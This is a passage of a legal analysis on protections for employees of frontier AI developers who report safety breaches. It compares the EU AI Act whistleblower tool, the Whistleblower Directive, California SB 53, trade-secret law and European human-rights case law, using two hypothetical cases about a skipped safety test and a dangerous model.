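The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems the AI Office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. The tool now also covers companies that use AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank.

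Insiders can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the Office ask questions without learning who is answering. According to Pingen, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The tool accepts anonymous reports, which some national channels may not, because the Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept them. If a company later identifies an anonymous reporter, the Directive still protects that person from retaliation.

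Insiders should choose the right form, because the Office also runs two channels that don't accept anonymous complaints. One is a complaints tool open to anyone who thinks an AI system the Office supervises breaches the Act. The other is for businesses that build on another company's model.

The tool also accepts reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so the employee in version B could use the tool. But the Directive protects only reports of breaches, and an invitation on a website cannot extend that protection to reports of dangers that break no law.

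It is hard to judge how well the tool works, because the Commission's page on it includes no figures on how many people have used it or what happened to their reports. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on external reports, if they have them centrally, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

### Staff employed outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An employee in San Francisco may therefore know about a breach of European law. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use the whistleblower tool, but EU law does not protect a California-based employee from retaliation.

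Cases in between are less clear because the Directive does not specify which country's law must govern the job. AIWI interprets it as protecting only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch also include people who work in the EU under a contract governed by non-EU law, and people who work elsewhere under one governed by EU law. Their reading is more convincing for staff in the EU. Otherwise, an American company could deprive its Paris staff of protection by choosing Californian law for their contracts, even though Article 24 forbids limiting these rights by agreement.

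A California employee who uses the tool has little protection under American law, because neither California's whistleblower laws nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers a report to the AI Office about a breach of European law. If the conduct also breaches SB 53, the employee can report it to California's Attorney General and send the AI Office only non-secret information. Even a document's title and date might help, since the Office can then demand the document from the company. AIWI adds that American insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC if the company materially misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

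### Breaking a promise of secrecy

Under Article 21(2) of the Directive, an insider who reports in accordance with its rules does not breach confidentiality agreements or other restrictions on disclosure, and does not incur liability "of any kind" for the report. The insider must have had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. The recitals mention non-disclosure agreements and extend the protection to civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability.

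The word "necessary" limits how much an insider may disclose. The recitals exclude from protection "superfluous information" that the insider had no good reason to think necessary. In version A, the employee can send the hidden passage but probably not the full set of test questions. A court should excuse the disclosure of a few irrelevant pages, because the rule depends on what the insider reasonably believed at the time.

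Sending secrets to the AI Office can be necessary, though a company might argue that it never is because the Office can demand documents itself. The Office first has to know that a document exists and have some reason to ask for it, and an insider may reasonably fear that the company will destroy the evidence. But if a short description would be enough to start an investigation, sending only the description is safer.

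**Trade-secret lawsuits.** Article 21(7) lets an insider rely on a protected report to have a lawsuit dismissed, including claims about trade secrets, defamation, copyright and data protection. According to the recitals, the company has to prove that the insider did not meet the Directive's conditions. Recitals are not binding by themselves, so national courts could differ on this. Even so, the insider starts in a much better position than Timothy Loftus did in the United States, where courts have mostly made the employee prove that the immunity applies.

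Companies in the EU usually bring trade secret claims under national laws that implement the Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943. Its Article 3(2) makes a disclosure lawful if EU or national law allows it. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a protected report meets this condition.

The Trade Secrets Directive also has its own exception for disclosures that the Whistleblower Directive does not cover. Under Article 5(b), courts must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This exception depends on the person's purpose, and it does not prevent an employer from dismissing them. Koivula and Koch write that insiders may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and also serves the public interest. That seems to merge the two directives' tests, because an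 insider who meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions does not also have to satisfy Article 5(b).

Article 24 bars any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving or limiting the Directive's protection. The ban covers agreements to take future disputes to private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not remove a departing employee's right to report, whatever the employee received in return.

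### Copied files and borrowed passwords

Article 21(3) protects insiders from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. According to the recitals, an insider may copy documents or take them off the premises even if the contract describes them as company property. The protection from civil and employment claims also covers someone who reads a colleague's emails, photographs the premises or opens files outside their normal work.

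The Directive should therefore defeat a claim like the one Loftus faced for carrying documents out of the office, if the documents were necessary to reveal a breach. Someone who copied a whole server would have less protection, because Article 21(4) leaves insiders liable for acts that were not necessary.

Hacking and physical trespass remain crimes if national law makes them so. In version A, this rule poses no risk to an employee who read the hidden passage as part of the job. A colleague who used someone else's password to find it would face more legal risk than one who opened an unfamiliar folder, because many countries could treat using the password as hacking. Article 21(7) might still defeat the company's trade-secret lawsuit, but it would not stop a prosecutor from charging the colleague who used the password with hacking.

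### Classified information and legal advice

The Directive does not override laws on classified information, legal and medical privilege, criminal procedure or the secrecy of judges' deliberations. Two of these exceptions could easily matter at a frontier developer.

The Directive, like the US federal immunity, would not excuse an employee who sent classified test material to the authorities, even as evidence of a serious breach. The employee could still report that the test was skipped, unless that fact was also classified.

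Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Suppose that in version A the company's outside lawyers had written a memo about whether it could release the model without the second test. The memo would be useful evidence, but the Directive does not let the employee disclose it. The employee can still report that the test was skipped, leaving out the legal advice, because the privilege does not cover that fact. According to the recitals, people bound to secrecy by professional rules, other than lawyers and health care providers, can qualify for protection if the information is necessary to reveal a breach.

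### Version A: was the skipped test a breach?

Suppose the employee in version A works in Paris and the developer offers the new model in the EU. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act has no simple rule that a developer must follow its own framework, so the employee has to connect the skipped test to one of the Act's duties.

The most likely one is in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

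A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has also agreed to follow its own safety framework. Breaking the Code is evidence of a breach of Article 55, but not automatically a breach, because the Code is voluntary. The evidence in this case is strong because the company had itself decided that a high score called for a second test and then released the model without one. The employee could reasonably believe that the company had failed to evaluate the model properly or deal with the risk, and that belief is enough for protection.

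The redaction matters less than in California because signatories to the Code send the AI Office a fuller report than the public sees. If that report also left out the skipped test, the employee could report the omission as an attempt to conceal a breach, which the Directive expressly covers.

### Version B: can a dangerous model be a breach in itself?

In version B, the company complied with SB 53 by following its own framework. Article 55 goes further because the law itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risks. If the company set its threshold far too high, it could follow its framework and still breach the Act.

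Xinhua's report on the Commission's announcement, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers must address. The list omits biological weapons, but the AI Act's recitals mention models that make such weapons easier to develop, which is close to what the employee saw in the trials.

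The company would reply that "mitigate" does not mean "eliminate". Every powerful model poses some risk even after mitigation, and the Code of Practice lets developers set their own criteria for how much is acceptable. If it followed the Code and the AI Office raised no objection, a court might well find that the company had complied. On that view, the employee simply disagrees with a lawful decision.

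The employee has the stronger case for protection, even if the company is more likely right about Article 55. Protection depends on whether the employee had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and first-hand observations from the trials could provide them. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and there is little guidance on how much mitigation the law requires. This probably helps the employee, because a mistaken belief about a duty is easier to defend when courts have not yet interpreted that duty.

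How the employee writes the report could make a large difference. Saying "This model is too dangerous" expresses an opinion, while reporting that the company's assessment ignored the trial in which the novice succeeded identifies a possible failure to assess a systemic risk. The employee must honestly believe this, which would be harder to show if they had conceded in an earlier email that the company had met all its legal duties. The employee may also need to disclose more than in version A, because there is no broken promise and the trial records are the main evidence.

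The Directive also defines a breach to include conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, which Koivula and Koch describe as covering the "spirit of the law". The AI Act aims to ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and a released model that helps people build biological weapons is plainly at odds with that aim.

This route is narrower than it first appears, because the recitals link it to the EU Court of Justice's case law on "abusive practices", which are formally lawful but defeat the law's purpose. In tax and farm subsidy cases, the Court has generally also looked for an intent to gain an improper advantage. A company would probably not meet that description if it set its threshold too high in good faith, but it might if it raised the threshold after seeing a bad result or chose an easy test to avoid adding safeguards. Evidence of either belongs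 at the top of the employee's report.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect reports about risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model, because it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers those risks. A covered employee in California may be better protected, since SB 53 protects warnings about a developer's activities whether or not it has released the model.

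If a court found that the employee in version B had no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive might still defeat a lawsuit over the trial records. The article covers "wrongdoing" as well as "illegal activity", and the employee could argue that wrongdoing includes knowingly selling a model that helps people make biological weapons. But the company could still dismiss the employee, who would then need protection under national employment law.

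## What may an authority do with the secrets it receives?

After an employee sends the hidden passage to an authority, officials decide what to do with it. They can keep it on file, pass it to another part of government, use it in a lawsuit or, within limits, discuss it publicly. The employee has little say in the decision and may never learn what it was.

### Where a report can go in California

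The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for its records. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the Act, along with the incident reports and risk summaries that developers file. If a journalist asked the Attorney General for the employee's letter in version A, the office could refuse. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on access. The Legislature's stated reason in SB 53 is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

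This exemption does not mention other employees, so a letter from the marketing employee would need a different one. The Public Records Act probably provides it, because it separately exempts records of complaints to the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services.

An exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a record, but does not usually forbid the agency from releasing it. SB 53 therefore does not by itself stop the Attorney General from publishing an employee's report, though other secrecy laws might. SB 53 does not require publication either.

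Section 22757.13(e) of the Business and Professions Code lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send a covered employee's report, or a report of a critical safety incident, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but an official who decided that legislators needed the technical details could still send them. SB 53 does not require the official to record the reasons, notify the company or ask the employee.

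The section also does not restrict what recipients may do with the report. The Legislature handles records requests under its own statute, the Legislative Open Records Act, and federal agencies follow federal law, so sharing a report can change which secrecy rules apply to it. Before sharing one, a careful official would remove the technical details or agree on conditions with the recipient.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. It has no such rule for employees' reports, even though an employee could send the same information.

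### What the yearly reports will leave out

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both annual reports may contain only "anonymized and aggregated information".

The two agencies must also omit from their reports anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits them from including. The Attorney General must protect the confidentiality of covered employees as well. A developer that redacts a safety document has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The agencies have no such duty, so readers may not be able to tell whether a report is short because little happened or because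 the agency left material out.

In version B, a reader might learn that the Attorney General reviewed four reports and that one concerned biological weapons. The Attorney General's report would not name the developer or the model. Because there are so few frontier developers, even the subject of a complaint could identify the company, which is a reason for the Attorney General to give even less detail.

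Both reports may leave some warnings uncounted. The Attorney General's report does not have to include warnings from employees who are not covered, or warnings that nobody in the office has reviewed yet. The Office of Emergency Services' report depends on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, so the office would have no duty to include the hack of Hugging Face that Pho described.

### What the Attorney General can do about each version

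In version A, the Attorney General can sue the developer under section 22757.15 for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The skipped test, the redaction and any statement that the company had followed its framework could count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that misled the public about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53 but face no fine under it.

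The Attorney General can also subpoena company records while investigating a suspected violation. California's Government Code makes it a misdemeanor for an official to disclose confidential business information obtained this way, with exceptions such as testimony in court. That rule does not cover information an employee sends in voluntarily.

The public could learn more from a lawsuit than from the yearly report. California courts presume that their records are open, and a judge may seal only as much of a document as an overriding interest requires. The public could therefore read in the complaint that the developer skipped a promised test, even if the test questions stayed sealed. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and might decide that the case is not worth bringing.

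In version B, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Office of Emergency Services also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General might be able to ask a court to stop the release under the state's unfair competition law, which forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones. But a judge might hesitate to call the release unfair, because lawmakers regulated this subject and chose not to limit how dangerous a model may be.

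More realistically, the Attorney General could pass the warning to the Governor or a federal agency, or ask the company for an explanation. The company might well cooperate, particularly if it feared new legislation, but it could also decline.

California may give officials more power over cases like version B. A California executive order in September 2026 asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events. Recommendations the governor announced in November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out. The employee's warning could then reach someone able to act on it, although the company would surely dispute that a test result below its threshold was an emergency. The legislature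 would still have to pass these proposals.

### Who reads the reports

To carry out SB 53, the Governor's budget for the year beginning in July 2026 requested eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, and two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists both requests and notes that the original estimates omitted the Office's costs because of late amendments to the bill. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests in full.

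Eight people could handle a few reports reasonably well, but the request covers all of the Department's work under SB 53, including enforcement. The budget papers do not show how many of the eight would read employees' reports, or whether any would know enough about biology or machine learning to judge the trial records in version B.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up an online portal under its cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can use the portal to confidentially submit reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risks. The page does not mention reports from covered employees, but an employee searching for the state's AI reporting page could easily find this one first and send a warning there instead of to the Attorney General.

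The Institute for Law & AI recommended that both agencies get access to specialists and work closely together. There are some signs of this at Cal OES, which Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined. In November 2026, the study still listed how to sort information about AI incidents among the design choices California faces at the start of implementation. Neither agency has to publish figures on the reports it has received until the first annual reports, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the channels work.

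### Keeping the employee's name secret

SB 53 sets no procedure for protecting an employee's identity at the agency that receives the report. If the Attorney General forwards the report to the Governor, the statute does not require anyone to remove the employee's name first.

The confidentiality duty on the Attorney General's hotline fills part of this gap. It also covers the employer's name and binds any agency that receives the referral. But the law does not define when the initial review ends. The duty also covers information disclosed through the hotline, so an employee who wrote directly to one of the Attorney General's lawyers might not be protected.

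If the state sues, the developer will probably try to find out who reported it. California's Evidence Code lets a public body refuse to identify a person who reported a violation in confidence, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. This would help the employee in version A. It fits version B badly, because that employee reported a danger, not a violation. The employee in version B would do better to send the warning through a lawyer who withholds the name. Even then, the details of the trials may identify the few people who attended them.

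The EU Whistleblower Directive is much more protective. Under Article 16, only the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports may learn the insider's identity, unless the insider explicitly consents. The same rule covers any information from which someone could work out who the insider is, which matters a great deal on a small test team. Authorities may disclose the identity without consent only where EU or national law imposes a necessary and proportionate duty to do so in an investigation or court case. They must normally tell the insider beforehand and explain why in writing. Member states must also penalise people who breach the duty of confidentiality.

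Article 16 is addressed to member states, so it binds a national authority more directly than the European AI Office. The Office's staff have a general duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties. An insider who uses the Office's whistleblower tool can also stay anonymous from the start. For someone who mainly fears exposure, anonymity is safer than any promise of confidentiality, because officials never learn the name and so cannot leak it.

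### What European authorities may do with the secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain through their work. They must protect trade secrets, source code, their own investigations and public security. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it. These duties are stronger than California's instruction to "strongly consider" the risks.

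The Directive also prohibits a competent authority that receives trade secrets in a whistleblower's report from using or disclosing them beyond what proper follow-up requires. In version A, officials could send the hidden passage to a biologist helping with the investigation, but could not publish it to embarrass the developer.

Article 78 does not affect officials' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell the public that a model is dangerous without revealing the test that showed it. The article's protection of trade secrets also has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. This exception suggests that lawmakers did not want trade secrecy to hide misconduct in every case, though it probably does not make every official a potential whistleblower.

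A member of the public can request the documents under the EU's access regulation, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. A journalist could therefore argue for release on public interest grounds, which California's flat exemption does not allow. However, the regulation has no public interest override when release would endanger public security, so a passage on biological weapons would almost certainly stay secret.

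### Federal agencies

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for US federal officers and employees to disclose certain business information they learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

The Act covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work" as well as secret formulas, so a cautious agency lawyer might advise against revealing even that a developer had skipped a test. An official needs legal authority to release such information, for example from a statute or a valid regulation. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. A developer that learned of a planned release could therefore try to block it.

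Publishing a secret can also cost the government money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. If an agency promises a company secrecy and then discloses its data, the government may have to pay compensation. The developer's claim would be weaker if the agency had promised it nothing and got the passage from an employee, but the risk still gives officials another reason not to publish.

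Public records requests are unlikely to get around these limits. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The exemption alone would let an agency release the material, but in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) a federal appeals court held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least the same information. An agency therefore usually has to withhold information covered by this exemption, unless another law authorises its release. Separate exemptions cover law enforcement records and the identities of confidential sources.

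Legal protection for a whistleblower's identity varies by agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, must generally keep secret any information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity until it has to give the information to a defendant in a public case. An employee should find out what protections the law provides at an agency before sending it anything.

### Members of Congress

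Members of Congress have more freedom to speak than agency officials do. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody may question them "in any other Place" about what they say during legislative work. If a senator read the hidden passage aloud at a hearing, the developer could not sue the senator for it and prosecutors could not bring charges. Journalists in the room could then report it.

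In the best-known example, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in June 1971 and placed the papers in its record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers as a book. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court also refused to protect a senator's press releases and newsletters. A senator who wants to reveal a developer's secret is therefore safer doing so in the chamber or at a hearing than on social media.

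Unlike most rules that protect insiders, the Clause applies even when no one has broken the law. A senator could describe the trials in version B and argue that Congress should forbid such releases. State legislators have similar but weaker immunities, so a report that the Attorney General sent to the California Legislature might become public in much the same way.

None of this protects the employee who supplied the passage. In Gravel's case, the Court allowed a grand jury to ask the aide where the classified papers had come from, as long as the questions did not touch on legislative acts. The federal trade-secret immunity would help in version A only if the employee made the disclosure in confidence. If the employee and the senator had agreed in advance that the senator would read the passage in public, the developer would argue that the disclosure was never confidential. The employee is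 safer asking the senator's office in writing to keep the secret, and leaving the senator to decide later whether to make it public.

The senator may have good reasons to say nothing. Reading out a passage on biological weapons could help an attacker, and either chamber can discipline a member who reveals confidential material. A member without technical staff may also struggle to tell whether the employee or the company is right about the trials.

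### When the public finds out

None of these authorities has a general duty to tell the public about a danger that an insider has reported. In version A, people may learn of the skipped test if the Attorney General sues or the AI Office announces a penalty. In version B, where there is no violation to cite, they would learn of the danger only if an official issued a public warning or a legislator raised the matter in a hearing. If nobody does any of this, the insider's warning may only be counted in a yearly report, and people will keep using the model without knowing that someone who tested it thought it was too dangerous to release.

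## When may an insider go public in Europe?

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects insiders who go public in two situations. The first is when an insider has reported to an authority and the authority took no appropriate action in time. The second is when the danger is pressing, or when reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless, and here the insider can publish at once. An insider who meets the conditions has the same protection from retaliation and lawsuits as someone who made a report.

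Public disclosure includes talking to a newspaper, and the recitals on EUR-Lex also mention social media, elected officials and civil society organisations. An employee who gave the hidden passage to a member of parliament or to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR would therefore probably have to meet Article 15's conditions. As with reports, the insider must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the law.

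### Waiting for an authority to act

An insider who chooses to wait before going public must first make an external report. Reporting to the company beforehand is optional and not enough on its own. Koivula and Koch describe this route as open after an internal or an external report, but the wording of Article 15 requires an external one.

A company has three months to give feedback, counted from when it acknowledges the report or, if it sends no acknowledgement, from the end of the seven days it had to send one. An authority has three months, or six in justified cases, but the Directive does not specify when that period begins. It could begin when the authority receives the report or when it acknowledges it, up to seven days later. A cautious insider would count from the later date.

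Suppose the employee in version A, who found that the company had skipped a promised test, first reports it on Monday 11 January 2027. On the cautious count, the waiting period ends on these dates:

| What the employee does | Authority has three months | Authority has six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to an authority on 11 January, with or without telling the company the same day | 18 April | 18 July |
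| Reports to the company on 11 January, waits for its deadline to pass, then reports to an authority on 19 April | 26 July | 26 October |

Reporting to the company first can therefore delay publication by more than three months. The Directive does not expressly require an authority to announce that it is taking six months instead of three. An employee who has heard nothing by early April should ask in writing whether the authority is extending the period, and why.

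A report to the European AI Office may not start the waiting period for going public. Article 15 refers to the deadline for "competent authorities", which the Directive defines as national ones. An insider could argue that the Office's own deadline should count too, since Article 6(4) treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national ones. That is the more sensible reading, because otherwise the Office could ignore a report indefinitely without freeing the insider to publish. Still, it is safer to send the report to a national authority as well.

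When the deadline passes, the insider may publish only if the authority took no appropriate action. According to the recitals, whether action is appropriate depends on objective criteria linked to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. Closing a case because the breach is clearly minor can be appropriate. An authority that only acknowledged the report has not acted appropriately, but one that opened a serious investigation in March probably has, even if the model is still on sale in late April.

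In version A, an authority that read the hidden passage and did nothing would find its inaction hard to defend. In version B, where the company followed its own framework, the authority might study the trials and conclude, with reasons, that the company had reduced the risk enough. That would probably be appropriate action, so the employee could not publish on this ground. The authority's conclusion would also weaken any later claim that the employee had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

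### Publishing at once

An insider may go public without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The Directive gives an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage as examples, and its recitals add physical harm to a person.

It is unclear whether the danger from an AI model can meet this test. In version A, the hidden score suggests that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody knows whether or when anyone will use it that way. The Directive defines neither "imminent" nor "manifest", and courts have had little chance to decide how the words apply to AI.

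The Directive's wording gives the employee some good arguments. A danger can be manifest, meaning obvious, without being about to cause harm, and the wording covers a "risk" of irreversible damage. Waiting can also be dangerous even when the probability of harm is small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the release creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Over three months, the chance would be about 0.25%, or 25 expected deaths.

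The company would reply that this arithmetic could justify publishing almost any worry about a powerful model, because even a tiny chance of a huge disaster produces some expected deaths. It could add that the exception is meant for cases when officials cannot act in time, whereas the AI Office can have a dangerous model withdrawn.

A court would probably care more about evidence that the danger already exists than about the exact probability. That evidence is fairly strong in version A. People are already using the model, the company itself had decided that such a score called for a second test, and California's governor has referred to apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products. The case would be even stronger if the company had published the model's weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. It would be much weaker if the employee feared only that some future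 model might escape human control.

In version B, the model scored below the threshold, and the employee relies mainly on having watched it help a novice. That danger would be hard to call manifest if colleagues at the same trials saw nothing alarming.

**Retaliation.** An insider may also publish at once if reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation. Most whistleblowers run some risk, so a literal reading could cover almost everyone, and a court is likely to look for a specific reason why reporting would be dangerous. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, and AIWI notes that only three designated staff members receive them. An employee who could have used that channel would have a weak argument, unless the details of the report would have identified them to the company anyway.

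**A low prospect of action.** The last ground is that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances. The Directive's examples are that someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or that the authority may be colluding in the breach or involved in it. An employee who saw managers deleting trial records would have a good case, though a quick report to the authority might save more of the evidence than a newspaper article. An employee probably couldn't rely on a general belief that the AI Office has too few experts, but proof that it had ignored several similar reports might be enough.

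### How much of the passage may the insider publish?

Even when an insider meets Article 15's conditions, the Directive protects them only for publishing what they reasonably think is necessary to reveal the breach. The same limit applies to reports.

In version A, an employee can describe the breach in one sentence: the model scored above the threshold, and the company released it without the second test it had promised. Anyone can compare that sentence with the published framework. The test questions and the laboratory protocol aren't needed to show the breach, so an employee who posted the whole passage would probably lose protection for those parts. The company could then sue over the protocol, even if the sentence describing the breach was still protected.

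Readers might not believe an anonymous sentence, particularly if the company denied it. That could justify publishing the score itself, or an image of the lines that record it with the rest covered. It does not justify publishing the protocol, because the employee can send the full passage to the authority, which can then confirm or reject the claim.

Version B is harder because the employee has no broken promise to quote. They have to explain why the company's assessment was inadequate, which means describing some of what happened in the trials. They could disclose that the model helped a novice overcome a difficulty that normally stops untrained people, and that the assessment ignored this. They do not need to name the difficulty or repeat the model's advice.

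### How member states have changed the rules

Article 15 sets minimum protections, which member states may exceed. Koivula and Koch report that states have implemented the article differently, often with restrictions that make public disclosure a last resort.

**France** has a broader whistleblower law, Sapin II, which protects people who disclose a threat or harm to the public interest even if nobody has broken a rule. In version B, an employee in Paris could therefore argue that the released model is a threat without having to prove a reasonable suspicion that it breaches the AI Act. The conditions for going public are otherwise close to Article 15's. French law also counts a report to a competent EU body as an external report, so inaction by the AI Office can allow the employee to go public.

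The insider must act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb. In May 2025, France's highest civil court ruled in the case of an employee who had gone to the French anti-corruption agency. It held that an employee acts in bad faith only by knowingly giving false information. But French law does not allow immediate publication that would harm national defence or security, and the government could well argue that publishing details of a biological weapon would do so.

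Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act makes it a little easier to go public after waiting for an authority to act. Insiders may publish if the authority took no suitable action by the deadline, or if they received no feedback about any such action. This helps an employee who cannot tell whether the authority is investigating quietly or has forgotten the report.

According to Cleary Gottlieb, the labour court in Braunschweig, Germany, ruled in June 2025 that the Act protects only reports made through designated channels and not, for example, reports to a supervisor. An appeal was pending in January 2026. If other courts agree, an email to a sympathetic official may not start the waiting period, even though the Directive requires officials who receive a misdirected report to forward it.

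**Italy** allows an external report only in certain cases, such as when the company has no working channel, has not followed up on an internal report, or is likely to retaliate. Many Italian employees must therefore try the company first, which could push the earliest date for publication in the example from April to July. This restriction is hard to reconcile with Article 10 of the Directive, which lets insiders go directly to an authority.

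Article 15 allows countries to have separate protection for people who talk to the press. The best-known example is Sweden, whose constitution lets people give information to journalists for publication and generally forbids public authorities to look for the source. The constitution gives much less protection to staff of ordinary private companies, because their employer is not a public authority.

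### Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights protects some public disclosures that Article 15 does not. This treaty is separate from the EU and also binds countries outside it, including the United Kingdom. Article 10 of the Convention guarantees freedom of expression, which states may have to protect even against private employers. An insider would first rely on Article 10 in the national courts and, after losing there, could bring a case against the state to the European Court of Human Rights.

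The European Court of Human Rights set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). In 2003 Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters the office had received. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament urged the Prosecutor General to get personally involved in a criminal case against four police officers. The other showed that one of the officers had an earlier conviction for abuses including illegal detention. The office dismissed Guja, and the Moldovan courts refused to reinstate him.

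The Court considered six things, which it has used in whistleblower cases ever since:

- whether the insider had another effective way to raise the matter
- how strong the public interest in the information was
- whether the information was genuine
- how much harm the disclosure did
- whether the insider acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The European Court of Human Rights found that all six criteria favoured Guja. Moldova had no procedure for reporting such matters, and his superior had known about the deputy speaker's letter for about six months without objecting. The letters were genuine and showed possible political interference in a prosecution, which outweighed the damage to the office's reputation. The Court found no selfish motive, and dismissal was the heaviest punishment available. It ruled unanimously in his favour and awarded him €10,000 plus costs.

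The European Court of Human Rights also held that an insider should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort. It applied this rule in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011). Brigitte Heinisch was a nurse in a Berlin care home run by a company majority-owned by the state of Berlin. For almost two years, she and her colleagues warned the management that there were too few staff to care for the residents properly. In December 2004 her lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud for not providing the care that families paid for. Prosecutors dropped the case within a month.

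The company then dismissed her over repeated illness. She and her supporters produced a leaflet that mentioned the complaint, and the company dismissed her again, this time without notice. A German appeal court upheld the second dismissal, but the European Court of Human Rights (2011) unanimously found a violation of Article 10. Official inspectors had criticised the same shortcomings, so her allegations had a factual basis, and she could not have known whether prosecutors would bring charges. Her decision to go to the prosecutors before the public also counted in her favour. *Heinisch* is therefore mainly a precedent for external reports and gives weaker support to someone who goes to a newspaper first.

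### When the conduct is legal

The third case comes closest to version B. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PwC, a firm that prepared tax returns for multinational companies. In 2012, he gave 14 tax returns and two covering letters to a journalist who had already used a colleague's much larger leak to expose how little tax such companies paid. The tax arrangements were legal in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed Halet, and he ended up with a criminal conviction and a €1,000 fine.

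Halet lost his first case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, as eucrim's *ECtHR* recounts. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a larger panel of the court's judges reversed that result by 12 votes to 5 and awarded him €15,000 plus costs. The Luxembourg appeal court had said that the tax returns contained no essential new information. The panel replied that a public debate can continue for years, and that ordinary taxpayers could understand a famous company's tax return much more easily than a complex tax ruling.

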